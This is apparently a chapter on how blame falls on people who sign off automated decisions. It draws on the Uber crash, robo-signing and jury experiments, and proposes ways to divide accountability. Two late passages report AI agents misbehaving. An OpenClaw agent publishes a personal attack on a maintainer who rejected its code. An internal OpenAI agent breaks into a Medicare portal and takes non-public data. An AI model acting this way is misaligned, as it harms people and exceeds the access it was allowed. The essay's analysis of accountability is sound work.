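A sign-off can put someone in this position even when it takes very little effort to give. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal that would have required drivers to "sign off" on an automated lane change by operating the turn signal. The officer's click also turns the software's proposal into her decision, but unlike a driver, who can check the next lane first, she has no way to check what she is approving.

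### Delegating the blame

Elish explains how blame can reach the signer without anyone planning it. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, studied people who do plan it. In *The Blame Game* (2011) he describes three groups of strategies that politicians, managers and front-line officials use to avoid blame:

- Presentational strategies change how people see the failure. The agency might tell reporters that "an officer reviewed and approved the decision".
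- Policy strategies involve choosing rules and procedures that are hard to criticise. A manager who follows the supplier's recommended workflow can say that he did what everyone does.
- Agency strategies, where "agency" means the division of responsibilities, arrange in advance who will be answerable when something goes wrong. Delegation is the main example.

Delegation often has good reasons. A minister can't decide every benefit claim, and an officer who sees the documents may decide better than her director would. Whether delegation serves to avoid blame depends mainly on whether power moved down along with responsibility. The benefits agency gave the officer the duty to approve decisions but no control over the pace or the screen. She can be blamed for a wrong decision because she approved it, while her manager can still take the credit for a shorter queue.

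Someone who delegates a decision may still be blamed for it if they visibly interfere, as a manager would be if a tribunal saw his emails demanding 400 signatures a day. A superior who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to set a target and leave the officer to work out how to meet it. The officer then seems to have chosen to sign unread files, though she could not have met the target any other way.

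An investigator seldom needs to know whether the manager intended this arrangement. Hood's strategies and Elish's crumple zone can both produce it, and the officer loses her job either way. Intention matters more to a forum deciding whether to blame the manager.

### Signs that the signer is absorbing blame

Five signs help to distinguish blame absorption from accountability. Each can have an innocent explanation, so an investigator should check that too.

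| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The inquiry stops at the signer | Whether anyone questioned the people who set the pace, bought the software or built it | Investigators looked at them and found no fault |
| Nobody asked the signer for her reasons | Whether a request for an explanation came before the penalty | She was asked and declined to reply |
| Refusing would have been punished | What happened to people who held back files | Managers punished only refusals that had no good reason |
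| The penalty changes nothing in the system | Whether the next signer has the same screen and the same time | The signer's own carelessness was the only cause |
| The signature clears the system's owner | Whether the owner cites the signature in its own defence | The owner gave her everything she needed to review the decision |

None of these signs shows that the signer was innocent. She may have ignored the files to watch football, while the agency may still be using her to hide the fact that nobody could have read them at the required pace. To separate her fault from other people's, investigators can ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same screen and the same 72 seconds. She is partly to blame if most colleagues would have caught the error. If a competent colleague would probably have signed too, disciplining her won't make the next wrong refusal any less likely.

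### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Like a signer, the driver was there to supply human judgement to a machine's decisions, although the car did not wait for her approval.

Within days, Elish notes, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and declined to rule out charges against the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board had not yet reported. It later found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off while Uber's software drove.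 Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The criminal case fits the blame-absorption thesis fairly well. It ended with probation for the person closest to the crash, which did nothing to make test cars safer. The police chief also cleared the company in an early remark, before anybody had examined its software.

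Other facts count against it. The driver had lawyers and could have put her case at a trial, so she had a forum. Braking was her job, and she could have done it at any moment. The safety board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the programme. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver could have watched the road, unlike the benefits officer, who could not have read 400 files.

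The board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, failing to deal with the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works, and having a weak safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed its testing, for instance by putting two people back in each car, and settled with members of Herzberg's family. The driver was at fault and could fairly be blamed for her part, but she was the only one to get a criminal record for a death to which the company's choices had also contributed. The prosecutor may have been right that those choices were not crimes. If so, the law itself concentrates blame on the operator, because one person's inattention is easier to prove than a company's carelessness.

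### Robo-signing

The "robo-signing" affair of 2010 is closer to the benefits office. In many American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. To avoid a trial, lenders commonly filed an affidavit in which an employee swore, from personal knowledge, that the borrower had defaulted and owed a certain sum. Homeowners' lawyers questioned one such employee, at GMAC Mortgage, under oath. He said he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, more than 450 each working day, and admitted that he had not checked what he was swearing to.

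The signer had more files than he could review, which may explain why he didn't read them. But he knew he hadn't read them, so his workload doesn't justify swearing to an affidavit that claimed personal knowledge.

Most of the five signs are missing here. The homeowners' lawyers asked the signer how he worked, and his answers led them to his employer. GMAC described the defects as procedural, which might have ended the matter, but attorneys general from all 50 states began an investigation. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required people who signed affidavits to have reviewed the evidence. The signatures became the main evidence against the companies instead of clearing them.

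In 2013, a judge sentenced the former president of DocX to five years in prison. DocX prepared mortgage documents, and its staff signed them in other people's names. She was not a junior signer, but critics could still point out that she ran a supplier and that the executives of the big banks avoided prison. Some blame may therefore have stopped with her instead of reaching those executives.

The two cases suggest that an inquiry reaches the people above the signer more easily when there are thousands of similar signatures. One distracted driver looks like a person who failed at her job, but an employee who signs 10,000 affidavits a month can't plausibly have set that workload himself. The benefits officer's lawyer should therefore ask for the records of everything else she signed that day.

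### Whom people blame

Experiments can show whether people tend to blame the nearest human even when they know who else was involved. In an early one, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

The more recent *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, reports two online experiments about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it, as well as that of the system itself and the nurse who operates it.

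In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Responsibility ratings for the nurse were about the same in the first two versions, but differed from those in the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. So changing an officer's role from approving decisions to monitoring them may not protect her from blame.

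The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system was under what philosophers call meaningful human control. This means that the system responds reliably to the reasons the people in charge would consider decisive, and that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands it. When the system failed these requirements, participants' ratings of the IT staff and the board changed significantly, which is interpreted in the abstract as blame moving up the chain. Their ratings of the nurse did not change. Participants apparently noticed that other people had designed the system badly, but did not treat this as an excuse for her.

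This is close to what Elish would predict for the nurse, though participants also blamed people higher up. The effects on the IT staff and the board were small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in the ratings. It is hard to say participants were wrong about the nurse without knowing how much she could see. Kiener, who denies that responsibility shrinks as more people share it, would not expect the nurse's share to shrink just because the board did something wrong.

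Jurors matter more to a signer than online participants do, because a jury can make her or her employer pay. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a study led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University on radiologists who miss something on a scan. The study asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from a company that sells AI for radiology, gives these figures:

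| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Some participants also learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced the share who found the radiologist liable for ignoring a correct warning from 72.9% to 48.8%. Jurors seem to assume the machine is reliable, and judge the human by that standard, until someone tells them its error rate. The benefits officer should therefore make sure any forum hears how often the second AI system's scores are wrong.

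This pattern of blame also creates a bad incentive. A signer who wrongly overrules the software looks worse than one who makes the same mistake along with it. If she mainly wants to avoid blame, she should agree with the software whenever she is unsure, which is what the sign-off was supposed to prevent. Agreeing protects her only partly, however, since half of the participants still found the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed.

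In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The extra reading left the patient no better off, but it meant the radiologist had formed an independent opinion first. Jurors can reasonably reward that, as long as the first reading was real. An agency could get the same benefit by having its officers click through two reviews, and a jury might not notice that the first was empty.

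All these participants judged short written cases and heard no cross-examination, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more informative than the totals.

### What signers think of their own responsibility

A signer may judge her own responsibility quite differently than a jury would. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one available. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would have a failure to judge.

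People who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than people who had two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to it. The differences between having two, four and six actions were not significant. Participants with one action could reject it, but hardly any did, and across the whole experiment people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting an action didn't save the drone, so Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

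An officer choosing between "approve" and "hold" buttons may face a similar pseudo-choice if holding a file brings a reprimand and no review. The officer may then feel that the software made the decision, while outsiders still see a human who approved it. No single experiment has compared how signers and outsiders see the same event, and the drone's overseers had nothing real at stake. But if the difference exists, an agency that wants signers to feel responsible would have to give them at least two options that could each affect the outcome.

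The drone experiment also shows what such an agency might lose. Participants made better decisions when they had only one action, because the AI always left the right one available. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight has any point when removing the human's choice improves the results. They did not test an AI that made mistakes before the final emergency, which is when a real choice would be most valuable.

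### Whether a human makes the decision seem legitimate

Agencies also add a signature because they expect the public to accept a decision more readily if a person was involved. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether this happens, and the results of other studies are mixed.

The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that human involvement increased acceptance of AI in routine government decisions, such as permit applications, but that the technology's cost and accuracy seemed to matter more. An agency may therefore gain more legitimacy by spending money on reducing errors than on having people sign decisions.

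In the study *Balancing automation and discretion*, 43 people applied to renew an identity card and to get social housing through a self-service kiosk that researchers secretly operated. In the three setups, an AI decided alone, an AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with advice from an AI. The measurements showed no significant differences between the setups, but the sample was too small to detect any except large ones. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement only if it was meaningful and not just symbolic. The benefits office gives applicants only symbolic involvement and doesn't disclose this in the refusal letter.

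Human involvement can make a decision seem less legitimate. China's COVID-19 Health Code combined a risk score with decisions by officials. People confident they posed no risk were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable when officials had taken part than when the system had made it alone. They may have suspected the officials of bias, or thought a person should have noticed the mistake. A claimant who learns that an officer approved her refusal could feel the same way, especially once she finds out about the 72 seconds.

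### Blaming the machine

A manager who wants to avoid blame can also point to the software. The public can't cross-examine it, and nobody can punish it with dismissal or a fine. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) studied arrangements in which no one can be held to account. They analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with people who work on AI, and drew up 20 questions for identifying such arrangements.

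Several of the questions concern how people escape blame. Companies can shift responsibility to users through disclaimers and terms of service, as Cursor does. They can also describe AI as inevitable or too complex for anyone to govern. Nguyen and colleagues use Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for what happened. The benefits officer fits one of their conditions, "nominal responsibility", in which someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene.

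They apply the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out long tasks on its own. In February 2026 an agent running on it proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him.

The agent had accounts on several sites under an identity that could pass for a human's, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. People who wanted to object could therefore object only to the agent. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its post and not to his own version of events. The agent published an apology and went on submitting changes to other projects. A person's apology normally suggests that she means to behave differently,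 but this one gave Shambaugh no such assurance.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. They conclude that accountability can be unachievable "regardless of effort" as long as an arrangement stays as it is. They accept, however, that most of the conditions would disappear if somebody changed the rules or the incentives. A site could require a named operator for every agent, for example. They also chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources, so their results are weak evidence about an office with a payroll and a manager.

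Forums can also refuse to let an organisation blame a machine. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues made the same point by saying that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner.

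An agency can blame the system when it speaks to one person and the signer when it speaks to another. It could tell the claimant that the system had found her ineligible, and tell the officer who signed the refusal that she had approved it. Both statements would be true, but neither would mention the manager. An investigator can check for this by comparing the letters to the claimant and the officer to see whether they give the same cause.

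## Assigning the account to people who can give it

Both letters can leave out the manager because the agency never settled what he answers for. Bovens thought it fairest for each person to answer for their own part, but after a mistake it is hard to establish what each person's part was. The agency would do better to decide who must account for what before it issues any decisions.

### Dividing the account

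Most sign-offs of machine decisions have five parts that somebody may need to explain: the choice to deploy the system, the evidence that it works, the error rate of a batch, the single case, and the handling of complaints. An agency could assign them like this:

1. For each part, write down the question that a tribunal or a claimant would ask.
2. Name one person to answer it. She needs the authority to have decided otherwise and the capacity to explain the decision.
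3. If she lacks either, give it to her or move the part to someone who has both.
4. Name one person who must make sure that every question gets a reply, whoever writes it.
5. If nobody can take on a part, stop letting the software make that kind of decision.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. That covers the choice to deploy, but an executive can rarely say anything useful about one claimant's file. In the benefits office, the five parts might go to five people:

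| Part | Question | Who answers | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to deploy | Why does the agency release decisions that nobody has read? | The director | Monthly error figures, and the power to hire staff or switch off the software |
| Evidence that the system works | Who tested it on old claims, and where did it fail? | The head of testing | The supplier's documents, and the power to block an update |
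| Error rate of a batch | How many of these decisions are wrong? | The officer | A full day to read 40 files, and the power to hold the batch |
| Single case | Why did the agency refuse this claim? | A caseworker | The whole file, enough time, and the power to change the decision |
| Complaints | Has the agency put the mistake right, and who else did it affect? | The complaints manager | The power to order payments and have similar files reread |

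The table has no row for the manager because the pace of 400 a day was part of the decision to deploy. If the director left the pace to the manager, the manager is accountable for it and the director is accountable for delegating it. The supplier has no row either, because a claimant usually can't make it explain anything. The head of testing therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to answer her questions.

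The caseworker has to decide the claim again, because perhaps nobody had reasons for the original refusal. In the Parliament of Australia's 2024 *Final report*, a Senate committee recommended a right to ask for meaningful information about how organisations make largely automated decisions with serious effects. The committee also supported creating a body to monitor automated decisions in government services. The royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from people on benefits, had already proposed such a body. A right to information helps the claimant most if the person who replies can also change the decision.

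### What the officer can truthfully sign

Under this division, the officer no longer signs 400 decisions as if she had considered each one. She could sign a statement like this:

> On 3 March the software proposed 400 decisions. A computer picked 40 at random, and I read those files in full. I compared the recorded facts with the claimants' documents, and each decision with the rules. I found one error and corrected it. I did not open the other 360 files. A second system scored those proposals. Both systems use the same employers' records, which I did not check with the employers. I did not test the software or the score. The director answers for releasing decisions that nobody has read, and the head of testing answers for the software. Anyone whose claim we refused can ask a caseworker to read the file within five working days and change the decision.

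A tribunal can test every sentence about the officer's own work by asking for the list of 40 files and the times she opened them. The second paragraph matters as much as the first, because a reader who learns only that an officer checked the batch will probably assume she checked all of it.

Each refusal letter should also say whether a person read that particular file. Telling 360 people a day that nobody read theirs will probably bring in more appeals, which may worry the agency, but some of those appeals will reveal errors it wouldn't otherwise have found.

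### What a sample can show

Suppose that 8 of the day's 400 decisions are wrong. The chance that all eight are among the 360 files the officer doesn't read is:

P(no error in the sample) = 360/400 × 359/399 × … × 353/393 ≈ 0.43

Each fraction is the chance that the next wrong decision falls outside her sample, given that the previous ones did. So the chance that her sample contains at least one error is about 57%. On the other 43% of such days, she would report a clean sample and eight wrong decisions would go out. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the office would have to read 124 files, which is about three officers' work.

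One day's sample is therefore a poor way to decide whether to release a batch, but the samples add up. After ten working days the officer has read 400 files. If she found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, *p*, comes from this equation:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0075

If the true error rate were above 0.75%, a set of 400 files would have no wrong decisions less than one time in 20. But a rate of 0.75% would still mean three wrong decisions a day, or 660 in a year of 220 working days.

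The calculation assumes that a computer picks the files at random and that the error rate stays the same over the ten days, so she would have to start again if the software were updated. It also groups all decisions together. If only a quarter of them are refusals, she has read about 100 refusals, and the upper bound for refusals alone is about 3%.

Above all, the calculation assumes that she recognises an error when she reads one. If she recognises only half of the errors she reads, the chance that she finds at least one of the day's eight errors falls from 57% to about 34%, and the upper bound after 400 clean files rises to about 1.5%. If a false entry looks genuine in every document she has, she will miss it however many files she reads. The agency can measure what share of errors she recognises by planting known errors in the files.

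Even if a sample showed with certainty that exactly 8 of the 400 decisions were wrong, the agency would still not know whether the refused claimant's was one of them. The error rate helps the director decide whether to keep using the software, but the claimant wants to know whether she met the conditions, and somebody has to open her file to find out.

### Answering for results or for procedure

Forums can judge people by their results, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or by how they went about the work, which they call process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that mostly emphasise the benefits of process accountability, but point out blind spots in that research. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), people decided whether to put more money into a product that was doing badly. Those who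 expected to answer for how they decided were less inclined to keep spending than those who expected to answer for the result.

An experiment with automated advice seems to favour holding people accountable for outcomes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave people simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid hadn't reported or to follow its wrong advice. But they had reliable instruments to check the aid against, so the result applies to an officer who has the claimant's documents and time to read them, but not to one who sees only a score.

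Feedback also matters. In a long forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their process, and the difference grew over time. The forecasters kept finding out whether they had been right and could change their methods. The officer usually hears about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, so judging her by her known errors would partly measure which claimants know how to complain.

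The director should therefore answer mainly for results, because she receives the monthly error figures and controls the staffing and the software. The officer should answer for procedure: whether she let the computer choose the files, read them in full and reported what she found. The head of testing should probably answer for both, since thorough tests are of little use if the system keeps failing in ways they should have revealed.

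It also matters whom the officer answers to. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information. An officer who knows that her manager wants a low error rate may be generous when classifying doubtful cases, so her reports should go to an auditor who has no stake in the error rate.

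### Whether blame makes signers careful

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It tends to help when people make mistakes through inattention and could correct them just by paying more attention to the information they have. These findings limit the argument managers might make for penalties for wrong signatures, that an officer who fears blame will take more care.

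The safety driver in the Uber test car met that condition because she could have watched the road, but a Cigna doctor who saw two codes and no patient records did not. The officer is between them. If she reads 40 random files with perfect care, she will find on average 0.8 of the day's eight errors. If the agency fines her for all eight, most of the fines are for mistakes she would not have caught however carefully she read. She could find more by picking the riskiest files, but only if somebody has told her which ones they are.

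An officer who can't avoid blame by being careful may try other ways, such as keeping fewer notes or agreeing with the software whenever she is unsure. In a review of research, Hall (2015) notes that accountability has been linked to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

The best reply is that fear of blame can help even if it doesn't improve the review of any single file. Officers might complain about the pace, refuse to sign or resign, and so force their manager to slow down, if they were hard to replace and could safely refuse. In the benefits office neither is true, and it would be simpler to penalise whoever sets the pace. The agency could test the argument by planting errors in files, warning half of its officers about penalties and comparing how many errors each group caught. If the warned officers caught no more than the others, the penalties would not be making anyone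 more careful.

### When to name someone although nobody is at fault

Sometimes a proper investigation finds nobody to blame, for example when an employer made an honest typing error that nobody else could have spotted. The claimant has still lost her income, and people may feel that someone ought to answer for it.

Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, asks when somebody who isn't fully responsible for a harm should step in and do what a responsible person would do, such as compensate or apologise. He proposes six conditions, all of which must hold:

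| Da Silva's condition | The typing error |
|---|---|
| The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial. | Met. She has lost income that she lives on. |
| The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to allow it. | Probably met. A clerk without software would have missed the error too. |
| Someone is able to address the harm. | Met. The agency can pay her and apologise. |
| Addressing it serves a purpose of responsibility, such as blame, compensation or apology. | Met for compensation and apology. Nobody deserves blame. |
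| There is a particular person or body whom one can fairly ask to do it. | Met by the agency and its director, but not by the officer. |
| Nothing else would serve the same purpose. | Not met for compensation if a fund pays without asking who was at fault. |

The agency should therefore pay the claimant from the fund without naming anyone, and the director could apologise on its behalf.

Da Silva gives two examples to show why the fifth condition matters. In one, a shipping company makes a middle manager fully responsible for every crash, although the job has low pay and almost no duties. In the other, several teams build a medical AI system, and the licence requires them to name somebody who will answer for its errors. A lottery picks one team to make the choice, and that team votes for its least popular member. Both arrangements identify someone as responsible, but it would be unfair to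 hold either person to that. Da Silva also thinks it unjust to make one programmer, even one with a real role, answer for every harm from a tool that benefits thousands of people.

Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith are more permissive. They imagine a corporation that has contaminated a water supply and asks a cleaner, who had nothing to do with it, to resign and make a large donation on its behalf. They accept this if the cleaner agrees freely in exchange for generous compensation. Da Silva disagrees, partly because the cleaner couldn't properly apologise for the contamination. This objection is convincing when the people harmed want an apology or an explanation, but less so when they only want clean water and don't mind who pays for it.

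The second condition is of little use once the harm has happened, because the gap is then unavoidable in the sense that nobody can undo it. Da Silva accepts this and thinks the other five can still guide people. For an agency, the sixth condition is probably the most useful, because it makes managers look for a way to compensate the claimant before they look for somebody to name.

### OpenAI before an Australian committee

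An organisation may have to answer for something that none of its people approved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates this to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

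On 6 October the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon began by apologising, then said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. When the committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone directly to ministers, he said people had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

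The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. He promised the company would in future notify those affected even if it had only partial information, and he supported a legal duty to report such incidents. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

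Much of this was accountability by Bovens's definition. OpenAI explained itself to a forum that could question it, and the chair passed judgement. Kwon could answer for the delay because people at OpenAI had chosen to wait, and he could commit the company to a different practice. He couldn't give anyone's reasons for breaking into the portal, because nobody had decided to do it. The company could answer for running an agent without the usual safeguards, for what the agent could reach on the internet, and for how long nobody noticed. In the benefits office, questions like these would go to the director and the head of testing.

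Kwon's reference to "people" also didn't make clear who had decided to wait. Thompson made the same complaint about the September 11 commission's report. Parliament needs to know the decision-maker's post, not to punish somebody, but because it is otherwise hard to judge whether the new practice gives whoever holds that post enough authority to notify a government quickly.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It plans to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties and to require AI companies to report breaches, with legislation to follow in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has not released the full review, and that the prime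 minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested this was for national security reasons.

One recommendation is to consider a new criminal offence for companies that develop harmful models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the proposed wording, which would apply if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The offence would suit acts that nobody approved, because a court would examine the company's precautions and wouldn't have to find someone who approved the act. But the government has agreed only to consider it. Bot Mutiny also cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

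As of 1 December 2026, the known consequences for OpenAI were therefore mainly bad publicity, its own promises and the prospect of stricter laws. Bovens would count the publicity as a consequence, but a forum trying to deter other companies would probably want more.

### How a divided account can fail

If several people are each answerable for part of a decision, a claimant may still not get an answer from any of them. Kiener's abundance of responsible people is little help to her if the officer refers her to the head of testing, who refers her to the supplier, who sends her back to the agency. The Medicare warning was also delayed among people who each had a role in handling it. Services Australia's security staff didn't start looking into OpenAI's email until about 36 hours after it was sent, during a daily check of the inbox. According to documents that a minister tabled in November, nine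 days passed before the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach.

In the benefits office, the complaints manager should have to reply to the claimant by a fixed date and get the answers from her colleagues herself. If they miss the date, the agency could pay the claim provisionally until somebody has read the file. This would spare the claimant the cost of their delay and give the director a reason to ask what caused it.

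People can also file paperwork in place of a review. The officer could copy yesterday's statement and change the date, and the head of testing could approve an update after filing the supplier's brochure. Asking for longer statements won't prevent this, especially if software can write them. An auditor could pick one of the officer's 40 files without warning and ask her what the claimant's documents showed and why she accepted the decision. She may not remember every file, but she should be able to explain the decision with the file in front of her. If she can't, and she also misses most of the errors that the agency plants, her statements are very weak evidence that she reviewed the files.

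For some decisions, nobody can give an account, even if the agency divides it among several people. This can happen when nobody can explain the score, when the agency can't test the software on the claims that matter, or when the harm is irreversible by the time a caseworker opens the file. Naming someone in these cases would only provide someone to blame, so the agency's remaining choice is not to delegate that kind of decision.

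The agency could still use the software to grant claims, but not to refuse them. If 100 of the 400 daily decisions are refusals and each takes 12 minutes to read, reading them all would take 20 hours a day. Three officers could do that, whereas reading every file would take ten. Wrongly granted claims would still cost public money, and some claimants might later have to repay it, so the agency should keep sampling the grants. If it hired only two officers, a queue would build up, but the director could explain it because she would have decided how many to hire.
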